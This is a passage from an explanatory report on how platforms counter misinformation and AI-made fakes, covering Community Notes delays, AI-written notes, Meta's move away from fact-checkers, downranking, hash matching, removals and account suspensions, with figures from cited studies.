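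Estimates of the delay vary widely. DDIA found that the average time for a note to go live fell from more than 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025. R Street found a median of about six hours between a note's creation and its verdict, and an average of about 22 hours. A few notes that wait for months can greatly raise an average, and R Street's seven months of data couldn't include very long waits. The median is therefore a better guide to how long a successful note usually takes.

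Contributors also need time to find the post. Adding R Street's six hours to the 11.7-hour median wait for a first note on an AI-made image suggests that a visible note typically appears about 18 hours after the post. (Medians from different studies don't add exactly, and some posts' first notes fail.)

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, approved AI accounts have been able to propose notes on X, which human contributors rate under the same rules as human-written notes. R Street found that by March 2026, 24 such accounts had written 7.4% of all notes and 13.9% of displayed notes. X displayed 18.0% of the AI-written notes, about twice the rate for human-written ones. When raters reached a verdict, they rated 88.8% of AI-written notes helpful, compared with 68.5% of human-written ones.

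Part of this advantage comes from which posts the AI accounts write about. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human notes. The human rate was twice R Street's figure for human notes in general, which suggests that it was easier to get notes published on these posts.

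Li and Bakker attribute the AI writer's lower rate to timing. AI accounts can write about a post only after enough users have asked for a note. On posts with both human and AI notes, 66% of the human notes were older than the AI's. Later notes get fewer ratings, which lowers their scores. Individual raters preferred the AI's notes. Among left-leaning raters, an average of 80% of ratings of the AI's notes were "helpful", compared with 68% for human notes. Among right-leaning raters, the figures were 73% and 67%.

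The AI writer had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where it lacked tools such as reverse image search or watermark checks. This is a limit of one system, and the tools should be simple to add. Other AI accounts already focus on fakes, and they mark posts as containing manipulated media in 39% of their notes, compared with 13% for human writers.

AI writers have increased the number of notes on X but haven't yet made them much faster. In R Street's data, the median wait for a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI-written notes and 6.3 hours for human-written ones. To shorten the total delay, X would have to let AI accounts write about posts that nobody has flagged, but that would worsen their main fault, which is writing unnecessary notes. In about half of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes, the rater said the post didn't need a note, often because it was a joke.

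A small group now strongly influences which posts get corrections. According to Mündges, just eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, describes the people running such accounts as hobbyists and researchers. Notes already depended on a minority in 2024, when the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of the helpful ones, according to Indicator. It also reported that the number of people writing notes mostly fell during 2025. If several leading AI accounts rely on similar models, they could all make the same mistake about an image, and human raters would be the only check.

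Contributors' ratings don't always stop a false note in time. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that an AI account wrote a false note about one of the "No Kings" protests against President Trump, and a screenshot of it spread before contributors had finished rating it.

### Meta's switch from fact-checkers to notes

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its partnership with professional fact-checkers in the United States and introduce notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. *Community Notes*, Meta's description of the rules, sets out an agreement rule like X's and requires each note to link to a source. Meta also notifies some people who commented on or reposted a post before its note appeared, but not people who only viewed it. These notifications reach part of the early audience that X's notes usually miss.

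In September 2025, Meta's notes program had more than 70,000 contributors, who had written 15,000 notes, and about 900 of those (6%) had been published, according to Dataconomy (2025). A year later, Meta reported that the program had 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and that more than 200 million people in the United States had seen a note in July 2026.

Whether posts now receive more or less correction than before depends on the measure. Meta says it puts notes on twice as many American posts per day as fact-checkers used to label. Mündges takes the 50,000 to be published notes and compares them with the 49 million pieces of content that carried fact-checking labels in the European Union in 2025. The difference is so large mainly because Meta's software automatically copies a fact-checker's label onto duplicates of a false post. Notes can also spread to near-identical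 posts, but only within the same app and only if contributors agree. For AI fakes that hundreds of pages repost, automatic copying could matter more than the number of original checks.

Indicator examined Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025 and found that only 3.0% carried a corrective note. The equivalent figure for X was 20.5%. The unlabeled posts included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that its program is newer than X's and needs time. The 3.0% figure doesn't measure coverage of all false posts, since contributors may also be correcting many that AFP never checked, but it does show that notes have not replaced the fact-checkers' work.

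The data needed for a proper evaluation are not public. Meta gave the Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, figures on published notes and delays only in confidence, according to the board's opinion *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. The board therefore did not evaluate the American program, though it seriously doubted that notes so few and so slow could deal with harmful misinformation. In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, where fact-checking continues for now. In response, the Oversight Board (2026) urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, and noted that they often rely on fact-checkers' work.

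The switch also ended Meta's practice of showing a post to fewer people after American fact-checkers rated it false. Under Meta's rules, a note does not affect who can see a post or how widely people can share it.

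## Downranking: showing false content to fewer people

Downranking moves a false post further down the feed so that fewer people see it. A published note on X also lowers a post's views, without any deliberate ranking penalty, presumably because people who read the note share the post less.

### How a penalty changes a post's place

X's feed is a convenient example because the company has published much of its code. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the version from 2023. When a user opens the feed, X collects about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user follows. A neural network estimates how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways, and X combines these estimates into a score:

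score = 13.5 × chance of a reply + 1.0 × chance of a repost + 0.5 × chance of a like + terms for other reactions.

A post with a 1% chance of a reply, a 3% chance of a repost and a 7% chance of a like scores 0.135 + 0.03 + 0.035 = 0.2. Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top. (The weights X published in August 2026 count a reply as 5 instead of 13.5.)

The simplest penalty multiplies a false post's score by a number below 1. X already lowers scores for reasons other than falsity. According to *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, the codepointer blog's guide to X's code, X lowers the scores of an author's later posts so that nobody dominates the feed, and of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

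How many views a penalty removes depends on the competing posts. Suppose each user scrolls through 50 posts. A false post then reaches a user only if it beats the fiftieth-best score among the other candidates, which is that user's cutoff. Suppose also that 100,000 users have the false post among their candidates, that it scores 0.2 for all of them, and that a penalty halves this to 0.1. The penalty then hides the post from the users whose cutoffs are between 0.1 and 0.2.

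| | Users with a cutoff below 0.1 | Users with a cutoff between 0.1 and 0.2 | Views without the penalty | Views with the penalty | Fall in views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 72,000 | 8,000 | 80,000 | 72,000 | 10% |
| Busy day | 4,000 | 76,000 | 80,000 | 4,000 | 95% |

The penalty also has less effect on very popular posts. A post that scores 0.6 would still score 0.3 after the penalty, which is above every cutoff in the table. So on a busy day, a fixed penalty can remove almost all of an ordinary false post's audience but leave a viral one with most of its audience. Meta explains in *Types of Content We Demote* that the strength of its penalties depends, among other things, on how often the poster has broken its rules and how confident its systems are.

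A platform could also change its scoring rule. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm and simulated how posts from the 2024 American election would spread under different rules. Posts linking to low-credibility websites got 33.0% of their engagement from replies, compared with 46.4% for equally popular posts linking to high-credibility ones. In the simulations, changing the rule's weights did little to reduce the relative exposure of low-credibility posts, and sometimes increased it. Scaling down the score of any post unlikely to attract enough replies and quotes shifted views away from low-credibility sources without reducing total engagement.

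Such a rule can work before anyone has checked a claim, which is useful when notes take most of a day to appear. It might limit the spread of AI-made fakes more than that of miscaptioned photographs, since Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI images owe their popularity mainly to likes. But it would also limit the spread of harmless pictures that people like without discussing. The simulation doesn't show how well the rule would work on AI images, because Li and Gao rated each post by the website it linked to, so a picture without a link had no rating.

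### Between a label and removal

*A dual typology of social media interventions and deterrence mechanisms against misinformation* (2025) classes downranking as less coercive than removal and hard for users to notice. Downranking doesn't tell viewers that a post is false, so those who still see it have no added reason to doubt it, and the rest may meet the same claim elsewhere without a warning. The post also stays on its author's profile, where anyone can find it and copy the link.

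A label makes viewers less likely to believe false content, and downranking reduces the number of people who see it, so a platform can gain from using both. In the earlier example of 100,000 viewers, a label left about 42,000 believers and halving the audience left 25,000. Both together would leave about 21,000.

Outside the United States, Meta combines labeling with downranking. According to its page *Fact-Checked Misinformation*, it labels and demotes posts that fact-checkers rate "False", "Altered" or "Partly False". It generally labels posts rated "Missing Context" without demoting them. Hiding these posts would do more harm, since parts of them may be true.

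Platforms also have several related measures, each of which limits a different way for a post to gain an audience or reward its author:

- **Exclusion from recommendations.** Meta filters fact-checked posts out of Explore, Suggested Posts and Reels, where people mostly see accounts they don't follow. X can also remove a post from search results, trends and both of its main timelines, so that only visitors to the author's profile find it.
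- **Blocked resharing.** X can turn off reposts and quotes on a post that breaks its rules. This stops chains of reposts, though people can still share a screenshot.
- **Loss of income.** X can stop advertisements from appearing next to a post. Meta doesn't allow fact-checked posts in advertisements, and pages, groups and websites that repeatedly share false content lose the ability to earn money or advertise.
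- **Penalties on repeat offenders.** For 90 days, Meta shows all of the offender's posts to fewer people, and it may warn users who try to follow the account.

X limits the reach of posts that violate its policies, according to its help page *Our range of enforcement options*. A false post that violates none of those policies stays in the feed as usual. Meta's penalties, described in *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*, require a fact-checker's rating. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Community Notes may replace fact-checking in Latin America too. Meta's penalties for false content would then end there, as they did in the United States, unless Meta finds another way to trigger them.

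### Facebook's penalties for repeat offenders

Facebook first applied its repeat-offender penalties to pages and websites, then to groups, and later to individual accounts, as announced in *Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation* (2021). In *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions*, Vincent, Théro and Shabayek (2022) tested the penalties' effect on groups and websites. A Facebook employee had told a journalist that two strikes within 90 days could trigger the penalty, so the researchers looked for groups and websites with at least two fact-checked falsehoods in that time. They also searched for groups whose administrators had posted Facebook's penalty notice. They couldn't see how many people had viewed each post, so they counted reactions, shares and comments.

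| Sample | Comparison | Median change in engagement per post or article |
|---|---|---|
| 81 groups that posted the notice | 30 days after the notice and 30 days before | −16% |
| 138 groups that repeatedly shared false links | Periods with two or more strikes and other periods | −31% |
| 275 websites with widely shared false articles | Periods with two or more strikes and other periods | −41% |
| 168 other websites, mostly with smaller audiences | Periods with two or more strikes and other periods | −47% |

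The study had no control group, so something other than the penalty could explain part of the fall. For example, groups may collect strikes when a false story is unusually popular and then return to their normal level of engagement. An earlier study by Théro and Vincent partly tests this. It found that engagement with Facebook pages fell by about 50% after two strikes in 2019 and 2020, while engagement with groups, which the policy did not yet cover, didn't fall. If sharing false stories lowered engagement by itself, groups should have lost some too. The later study could also understate the effect, because its researchers didn't have all of Facebook's fact-checks, so some of their "normal" periods probably included penalties.

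Although engagement per post fell, the groups' total engagement showed no downward trend during 2021. The websites' total engagement on Facebook did fall after mid-2020, but Facebook's penalties probably weren't the cause, because shares of their articles followed the same pattern on Twitter, which had no fact-checking partnership. The groups' flat totals suggest that the penalties didn't drive repeat offenders out of business, but the penalties may still have had some effect, since nobody knows how popular the groups would have been without them.

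The notice did little to change the groups' behavior. The 81 groups published a median of 14.4 posts a day before it and 11.9 after, a difference that could be due to chance. About 10% of their links led to low-credibility websites both before and after. The penalty lowered everything a group posted, including the links to other websites, which made up about 90% of a typical group's links.

A group could cancel a strike by deleting the false post, and a page or website could do so by adding a correction. Vincent and colleagues worry that offenders can exploit this and suggest counting a cancelled strike as half a strike. However, an early deletion is a good result, since it stops the false post from spreading. The rule is a loophole mainly for groups that delete a post after most of its audience has seen it. (Vincent heads Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation that supplied some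 of the data and has Facebook as a customer.)

### A feed without reshared posts

Penalties like Facebook's reduce engagement, but they don't necessarily change what people believe. The closest randomised test is *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). During the 2020 American election, the researchers removed all reshared posts, whether true or false, from the Facebook feeds of randomly chosen, consenting users for three months. Reshares make up about a quarter of the posts people see on Facebook, according to the R Street Institute's summary.

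The users whose feeds had no reshared posts saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. Their political beliefs and opinions did not detectably change. They also knew less about the news, so removing reshares cut useful information along with false information.

This is weak evidence against downranking false posts, because the researchers measured broad attitudes, such as how warmly participants felt towards Republicans on a scale from 0 to 100, according to the blog tecunningham (2023). Such feelings rest on years of experience, and three months of a different feed might not change them much. But someone who never saw the fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon would not have believed it happened, whatever their feelings about political parties. The experiment does count against the broader hope that slowing the spread of content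 will quickly make people less polarised.

### A simulation of combined measures

Testing several measures together on a live platform would require the platform's cooperation, so Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) simulated them in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*. They fitted a model from infectious disease research to about 10.5 million tweets from 454 bursts of activity around false or misleading stories during the 2020 election, then reran each burst with different measures in place. In the model, each tweet exposes the author's followers to the story and raises its "virality", which fades over time and determines how many posts follow in the next five minutes.

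Deleting everything about a story four hours after the burst began cut the total number of posts by 55.6%. Reducing virality by 10% at the same point, which the researchers call a circuit breaker, lowered the total by 45.3%. Deletion prevents every later post, so about 44% of the posts must have appeared in the first four hours. The circuit breaker prevented roughly four-fifths of the posts that would have come later.

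It would be easy to read this as proof that a mild penalty works almost as well as deletion. But the model measures virality on a logarithmic scale:

expected posts = baseline × e^(β × virality),

where β is how strongly virality drives posting. If a story has raised posting to 1,000 times its baseline, a 10% cut in virality multiplies the expected number of posts by 1,000^(−0.1), or about one half. The 45.3% figure is therefore the result of a heavy penalty.

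The researchers then combined modest versions of several measures. The platform applied the circuit breaker to 5% of stories after two hours and deleted 20% of those after four hours. Prompts to think before sharing reduced sharing by 10%. Accounts that Twitter had already removed stayed banned, and verified accounts and those with more than 100,000 followers were banned after spreading three false stories. Together, these measures cut posts by 53.3%, and a stricter version cut them by 63.0%.

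Downranking and deletion could have contributed little to the 53.3% reduction in posts, because even deleting 5% of stories immediately would prevent only about 5% of posts on average. Most of the reduction came from the prompts and bans. On its own, a 10% cut in sharing reduced posts by 26.4%, although results from surveys and live platforms differ on how much prompts and labels change sharing.

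Bans on large accounts may work less well against AI-made falsehoods, which Drolsbach and Pröllochs found tend to come from smaller accounts. In the simulation, banning repeat offenders above a certain number of followers had a pronounced effect only when the threshold fell to about 10,000, which meant removing very many accounts. Someone who is banned can also use AI to fill a new account with pictures immediately, so they lose less from the ban.

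### The objection to secret demotion

The main objection to downranking is that a platform can do it without telling anyone, a practice known as shadowbanning. Authors will probably notice and complain if a post is removed, but they can't tell whether a post got few views because of a penalty or a lack of interest. Mistakes then go uncorrected, and a platform could suppress opinions it dislikes. X denies limiting posts because of their authors' views. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* recounts that critics accuse its owner, Elon Musk, of boosting his own posts and holding back his opponents', while many conservatives felt that Twitter restricted them before he bought it.

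Researchers, like the people who post content, have trouble telling when a platform is downranking it. To find out when Facebook had started penalising groups, Vincent and colleagues had to search for groups complaining about it. Most of the 100 complaints they found came after February 23, 2021, but three dated from the summer of 2020, before Facebook had announced the policy. They suspect Facebook was running an unannounced trial.

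Demoting posts secretly is especially risky if software chooses which ones. Where AI-made images are rare, most of the images that even the best detector flags are genuine photographs. A platform that demoted images on that evidence alone would mostly penalise real photographers, who might never find out.

Platforms can notify the author of a downranked post and allow an appeal. In April 2023, X began labeling posts whose reach it had limited for breaking its rules. Both the author and viewers can see the label, and the author can appeal. Meta notifies people whose posts fact-checkers have rated. A notice could also help deliberate deceivers by alerting them to open a new account. The notified groups in Vincent's study showed little sign of this, but they were established communities that could have lost members by starting over.

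Platforms can also publish their rules. Meta keeps a public log of changes to its *Content Distribution Guidelines*. In July 2025 it removed fourteen types of content from the list of those it demotes, including posts by repeat violators of its policies and posts that show signs of suspicious virality. Meta gives no reason in the log for removing either, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the old rules had worked.

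X went further in August 2026 by publishing more of its ranking and filtering code, including the weights, and testing a tool called Under the Hood that reports penalties to users. *I tried X's official shadowban checker, "Under the hood"* (2026), a post on Roboin Blog, describes the blogger's own report. X had marked two of the blogger's 383 July posts as possible spam and hidden them from recommendations to people who didn't follow the account. The report did not identify the two posts, so the blogger could not judge whether X had made a mistake.

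Outsiders can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes, and the Knight First Amendment Institute warned after the 2023 release that people could use the code to manipulate the feed. If a reply counts 13.5 times as much as a repost, for example, a network of fake accounts can promote a post by replying to it. Publishing statistics would help deceivers much less. A platform could report how many posts it demoted as false, how many views they lost and how many appeals succeeded, which would let researchers measure the effect of demotion without relying on complaints.

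## Removal: what it stops and what it does not

Removing a post stops people from opening it, at least on that platform, whereas anyone with the link can still open a downranked post. A platform can delete a single item, or hide it only from users in a country where it is illegal. It can also look for copies to delete and block new ones as people upload them. Or it can suspend the account, which usually takes down all its posts, including accurate ones, and stops it from posting more.

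### Finding the copies

Deleting one post does little if a hundred accounts have uploaded the same picture. To find copies, a platform calculates a short string of digits, called a hash, from each uploaded file and compares it with the hashes of items it has already judged. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a guide to automated content analysis, stresses that such a system needs a library of known items. Somebody must therefore establish that the first copy is false before the software can find the rest.

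Exact matching uses a cryptographic hash, which changes completely if a single pixel changes. It catches only identical files, so it misses copies that someone has cropped or an app has recompressed.

Approximate matching uses a perceptual hash, which changes only a little when the picture does. Facebook's version, PDQ, summarises a picture's broad pattern of light and dark as a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. It records a 1 for each number above the grid's median and a 0 for the others, which gives 256 digits. The difference between two pictures is the number of positions where their digits differ. According to *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), a test of Facebook's matching tools, unrelated pictures should differ in about 128 positions on average, and PDQ's designers treat a difference of 30 or less as a confident match. A companion tool matches videos. According to Meta's *Building the child protection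 ecosystem*, companies can also exchange hashes, so that an item one company has found is easier for the others to find.

A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also more unrelated images. *SoK* (2023), a review of moderation on encrypted services, gives the lowest known rate of false matches for perceptual hashes as 3 in 100 million. At that rate, the 4.5 billion images shared on WhatsApp each day in 2017 would produce about 135 false matches a day. Exact matching would probably not produce one in the age of the universe. An AI detector that wrongly flags 1.6% of genuine photographs, like the best one that Yu and colleagues tested, would flag about 72 million images a day if all those images were genuine. A platform can therefore automate the search for copies much more safely than the detection of AI-made images.

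Matching has two weaknesses against false AI content. Someone whose fake keeps getting removed can generate another picture of the same invented event, which will have a different fingerprint. Matching also identifies only the picture, not the claim made about it. If a platform deleted every copy of the 2015 photograph of the Burj Khalifa in fog, it would also delete honest posts about fog and fact-checks that reproduce the picture. Automatic deletion works best for items that are harmful whatever the caption, such as fake sexual images of real people.

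### Removal compared with a note

Slaughter and colleagues studied notes, but their figures also give an upper limit on what removal could have achieved. When the typical note appeared, only about 25% of a post's lifetime reposts and 41% of its views were still to come, so deleting the posts at that moment could have prevented at most those percentages on the platform. The notes prevented 11.6% of reposts and 5.5% of views, so removal could have prevented about twice as many reposts and more than seven times as many views.

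The comparison of views flatters removal, because people who see a post with a note also see the correction. Out of every 100 views that a post would have received without a note, about 59 come too early for either measure. Removal prevents the other 41. A note prevents about 5.5 and leaves about 35 views that include the correction, so its total effect depends on how well it persuades those viewers:

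- If it lowers belief by 0.2 SD, as in the earlier example where believers fell from 50,000 to 42,000, each corrected view does about 16% less damage. The note then prevents about 11% of the post's lifetime influence.
- If it works as well as the specific warning before the faked confession, which removed about 63% of the video's effect, the note prevents about 28%.

Removal prevents 41% in both cases, so it is better if it comes at the same time as the note. With the more persuasive note, a slower removal does worse once fewer than 28% of views are still to come. (The calculation assumes that everyone sees the post once and that nobody uploads a copy.)

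Slaughter and colleagues also grouped the posts by how soon the note appeared, and the ceiling is higher for posts that received notes sooner. The last column of the table is the lifetime fall in reposts divided by the fall after the note appeared.

| Time from post to note | Fall in later reposts | Lifetime reposts that the note prevented | Most that removal at that time could have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
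| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | about 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | about 28% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | about 11% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | about 2% |

A note added in the first 12 hours prevented nearly as large a share of reposts as removal in the next 11 hours could have, and more than twice the share that removal on the second day could have. The timing groups contain different posts, so differences in the kinds of posts that get quick notes may explain some of the pattern. Still, a delay of a day matters more here than the choice between a note and removal.

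Facebook's results were similar. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) used daily records of public posts by 2,551 American news publishers and influencers around the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Posts received 90% of their engagement within 30 hours. Before the attack, the median removed post had been up for 21 hours, and removal prevented an estimated 21.2% of the engagement it would otherwise have received. Nearly a week after the attack, Facebook began deleting older posts, and those 1,416 removals prevented less than 1% of engagement.

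Goldstein and colleagues could not tell whether Facebook or the publisher had deleted a post. They also missed posts that Facebook blocked before publication and many that disappeared within a day, so their data underrepresent Facebook's fastest removals, which would prevent the most engagement. Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025) applied the same measure to Facebook again in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, calling it "prevented dissemination." According to Northeastern University (2025), removal prevented 24% to 30% of predicted engagement, although most of the removed posts were spam.

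A simulation in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives a more hopeful result. It modeled the spread of illegal posts among about 10,000 linked accounts. Removal prevented 95% or more of the spread when it took less than nine hours on average, and about 60% of views when it took an average of one day. The X data imply that removing posts about a day old prevents much less. The results differ partly because removal times in the model vary randomly around their average. With an average of one day, about 39% of posts are removed within 12 hours, and those early removals account for much of the prevented exposure.

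The platforms' actual delays were far longer. For content that platforms classed as illegal in 2024, Truong and colleagues estimated average delays of 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook and 286 on YouTube, where most cases concerned copyright. But platforms report acting on illegal content in a median of less than 24 hours after being notified, so much of the delay probably comes before anyone flags the item. Truong and colleagues suggest removing only obvious cases immediately and making doubtful ones less visible while staff review them. This approach would also suit false AI content, because proving a claim false often takes most of the time in which the post spreads.

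### Trump's blocked tweets

Field evidence on blocked posts comes mainly from Twitter's treatment of Donald Trump. Sanderson, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Twitter flagged Donald Trump’s tweets with election misinformation*, followed his 1,149 political tweets from November 1, 2020 to January 8, 2021. Twitter put a warning label on 303 of them and left 830 alone. It blocked 16, which meant that users had to click to see the tweet and could not like it, reply to it or retweet it. (The 16 also include any tweets that Twitter made Trump delete.)

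When Twitter blocked a tweet, it did so within an hour on average, and retweets then stopped almost completely. Tweets with only a warning spread further and for longer than tweets without one. Twitter may have put warnings on the claims that were most likely to spread, so this comparison doesn't show that the warnings backfired.

The researchers then searched for the same messages on public Facebook and Instagram pages and on Reddit. The messages that Twitter had blocked appeared more often on all three than those it had labeled or left alone. On Reddit, they appeared in communities with more than five times as many followers. They also received more engagement on Facebook, but on Instagram they received the least.

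Sanderson and colleagues offer several explanations. The blocked messages may simply have been more gripping, since they were gaining retweets fastest before the block. People may have used other platforms as a substitute, or posted the messages in protest. The data can't show which explanation is right, and with only 16 blocked tweets, a few famous ones could dominate the averages. Twitter's block clearly did not keep the messages off other platforms, but it is unclear whether it caused more people to post them there.

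The Streisand effect is the idea that suppressing something draws attention to it. The evidence on suspended influencers mostly points the other way, as Google searches and Wikipedia views for them tend to fall over the following year. But when X attached notes to individual posts more than 47 hours after they appeared, later views were 13.6% higher than expected and replies 27.0% higher. These were notes, not removals, but a late announcement that a platform has deleted a forgotten fake could revive interest in the same way.

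### Facebook's vaccine removals

Removing many posts on a subject may not shrink the audience for that subject. In December 2020, Facebook announced that it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines and accounts that repeatedly posted them. In February 2021, it extended the policy to vaccines in general. Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, followed 216 public pages and 100 public groups that mainly discussed vaccines. They fitted a trend to the year before the removals began, projected it to February 2022 and compared the projection with what happened. They used pages and groups that favored vaccines as a comparison, to allow for events that affected both sides.

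| | Posts, as a share of the earlier trend | Engagement, as a share of the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| Antivaccine pages | 49% | 73% (margin of error 28% to 190%) |
| Antivaccine groups | 32% | 133% (105% to 169%) |
| Provaccine pages | 72% | 78% (69% to 88%) |
| Provaccine groups | 115% (92% to 145%) | 109% (97% to 123%) |

Antivaccine posts fell by more than half, but engagement with them did not detectably fall. In the antivaccine groups, engagement was above the trend even though posts were down by two-thirds, so each remaining post received roughly four times the expected engagement. The study's simulation of Facebook fitted the data best when it assumed that removals moved the audience to the remaining pages and groups instead of shrinking it.

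The margin of error for antivaccine pages is wide enough to include a fall of 72%, so the evidence that the policy failed is weak for pages and stronger for groups. Vaccines also became available just as the policy began. Interest probably rose on both sides, and the comparison is valid only if the two rises were about equal.

People who wanted the material could reach it in several ways. Some antivaccine pages and groups regularly posted the same link within 33 seconds of each other, so deleting one post left copies elsewhere. Facebook reduced this coordinated posting to about 41% of its earlier trend, but new groups joined in. Links to BitChute, Rumble and Gab, which have looser rules, became about three times as common. The remaining antivaccine pages also devoted more of their posts to claims of severe side effects, which fact-checkers may not yet have had time to examine.

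The replacement of removed content is likely to matter more for a campaign of AI fakes on one theme than for a single fake. The antivaccine pages had a committed audience that kept looking for more, and AI would make that audience easier to supply. The fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon had no such audience, and few people would have looked for a replacement. The data on Facebook's vaccine removals end in February 2022 and the data on Trump's tweets end in January 2021, before AI images became common online. Neither study measured AI-made items separately.

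### Suspended accounts

A platform can suspend people who repeatedly post false content instead of removing their posts one by one. After the attack on the Capitol, Twitter suspended about 70,000 accounts, including Trump's. McCabe and colleagues studied the results in a 2024 *Nature* paper, using a panel of 599,686 American users who had shared links during the 2020 election cycle. Twitter suspended 1,361 of them between January 8 and 12, 2021. According to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*, this group, about one user in 440, had shared 24% of the panel's misinformation.

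The share of tweets with links to misinformation then fell sharply. *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) attributes only part of the fall to the loss of the suspended users' own posts. Their followers also shared less misinformation, and some other frequent sharers, including believers in the QAnon conspiracy theory, left Twitter on their own. If the suspended users would otherwise have kept posting at the same rate, losing their posts alone would have cut the panel's misinformation by about a quarter.

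McCabe and colleagues could not reliably measure the size of the effect, because the attack and the news coverage of it may have changed what people shared. Their measure also counts only links, so it would miss a false AI image that someone uploaded directly.

Later work is less encouraging about the longer term. In *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) sorted the accounts behind more than 400 million tweets about vaccines, posted from February 2020 to December 2022, into 25 communities. The community that included Trump's account shrank sharply after the suspensions. Its odds ratio was 0.14, so a community that would otherwise have written 10% of the tweets would have written about 1.5%.

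Neighboring communities grew. From March 2021, the odds that a tweet came from right-wing influencers were 3.58 times what they would otherwise have been, and the odds for right-wing commentators were 2.74 times as high. For a community that would have written 10% of the tweets, these ratios correspond to shares of 28% and 23% respectively. Both communities also got more retweets per follower, and the websites they linked to became less reliable on average. Over the whole period, the share of vaccine tweets from skeptical communities rose from about 25% to about 60%.

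Broniatowski and colleagues conclude that Twitter's policies were at best effective in the short term. They describe associations and do not claim that the suspensions caused the growth. A group's share of tweets can rise because other people lose interest. Many users who supported vaccination may have had little to say once vaccinated, while vaccine mandates gave opponents a new grievance. The researchers address this by comparing skeptical communities with provaccine ones, but the comparison doesn't help if interest changed differently on the two sides.

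The two Twitter results can both be right. McCabe and colleagues tracked links to misinformation on all subjects until shortly after the suspensions, while Broniatowski and colleagues followed one subject for almost two years. Suspending accounts seems to remove a lot of false content quickly, but other accounts may replace it later if demand persists. Bak-Coleman and colleagues raised the same doubt before running their simulation, since smaller accounts might be enough to spread false stories without the large ones.

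Suspended users can also move to other platforms. When the social network Parler went offline in January 2021, activity on other fringe platforms rose. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* describes the research on suspensions as inconsistent, partly because some studies find that people who move meet more radical content on their new platform. False content usually reaches fewer people on a smaller platform, but those who see it may become more committed.

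### Lost records

Removal also destroys evidence about the false content. Once a post disappeared from Facebook, it also disappeared from CrowdTangle, the tool Facebook offered researchers at the time. Goldstein and colleagues could study removals only because another team had collected the posts every day for a different purpose. Even so, they had no pictures or videos from the deleted posts, so they couldn't check what Facebook had removed or whether it was false.

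Notes research has a smaller version of this problem. Slaughter and colleagues could not collect full repost histories for about 9% of their posts, which were deleted or private. The missing posts are unlikely to be a random sample, since authors and platforms tend to delete the worst ones.

When a platform removes a post, journalists lose the original file, which may still contain a provenance mark, and the replies in which users first spotted the fake. Viewers lose the correction they would have seen in a label or note. The platform could avoid most of these losses by keeping a copy for approved researchers and leaving a notice at the old address that explains what was false. This doesn't suit material such as fake sexual images, because keeping a copy can itself harm the person shown.

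### Mistaken removals

Estimates of how often platforms wrongly remove content are poor. Truong and colleagues cite figures that put the legal share of comments that disappeared from Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden in 2023 at between 87.5% and 99.7%. These figures don't measure wrongful removal, because they include comments deleted by the users who posted them, and a legal comment can still be spam or break a platform's rules.

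Under Facebook's vaccine policy, 37 of the 114 antivaccine pages had disappeared by February 2022, and so had 12 of the 102 provaccine pages. Some of the provaccine pages may have broken other rules, or their owners may have closed them, so the 12% is not an error rate. But it suggests that a policy against one side's false claims can also catch people arguing against them, perhaps because both sides use the same words and pictures.

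Removing posts quickly makes mistakes more likely, because reviewers have less time to check the claim and its context. It also makes mistakes harder to repair. If a Facebook post receives 90% of its engagement within 30 hours, a genuine photograph that the platform deletes after one hour and restores after three days loses most of its audience. A wrong label does damage too, but people can still see the photograph and argue about it while the photographer appeals.

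## What platform rules and laws require

Few rules require a platform to remove an item merely because it is false. Rules that apply to AI fakes usually require a label if they are based on AI origin, and removal if they target a specific harm, such as sexually humiliating someone or giving voters the wrong date.

### Meta's move from removal to labels

Meta's first rule on deepfakes, announced in January 2020, required removal. Facebook would remove a video only if it was made with AI and made someone appear to say words they had not said, in a way an average person wouldn't notice (announcement reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media*, 2020). The full policy exempted satire and videos edited only to omit or reorder words (Meta, 2020).

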